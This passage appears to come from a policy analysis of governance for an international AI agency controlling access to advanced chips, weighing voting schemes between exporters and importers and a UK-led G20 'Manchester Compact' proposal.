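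Votes in an international agency would be hard to divide. Suppose it had 30 member countries, five of which made advanced chips or the machines that produce them. With one vote each, a majority of 16 importers could demand chips from the exporters, who would probably leave. If votes followed each country's share of the world's compute, the United States could decide most questions almost alone.

The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in poorer countries, compromises in formal votes by requiring support from 60% of its members and from members who provide 60% of the money. The AI agency could similarly require a majority of each group, here three exporters and 13 importers, before it withdrew a country's certificate. A deadlock would leave the certificate in place, so exporters would want the right to suspend shipments briefly in an emergency.

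The British proposal is much looser. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A commitment to beneficial use might include access to chips, but principles alone wouldn't give a buyer who was refused chips anywhere to appeal.

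The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States could reject any wording that restricted its licences. Brazil and Indonesia are members and could at least object. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are not members, so they could attend only if Britain invited them, and guests can't block a text.
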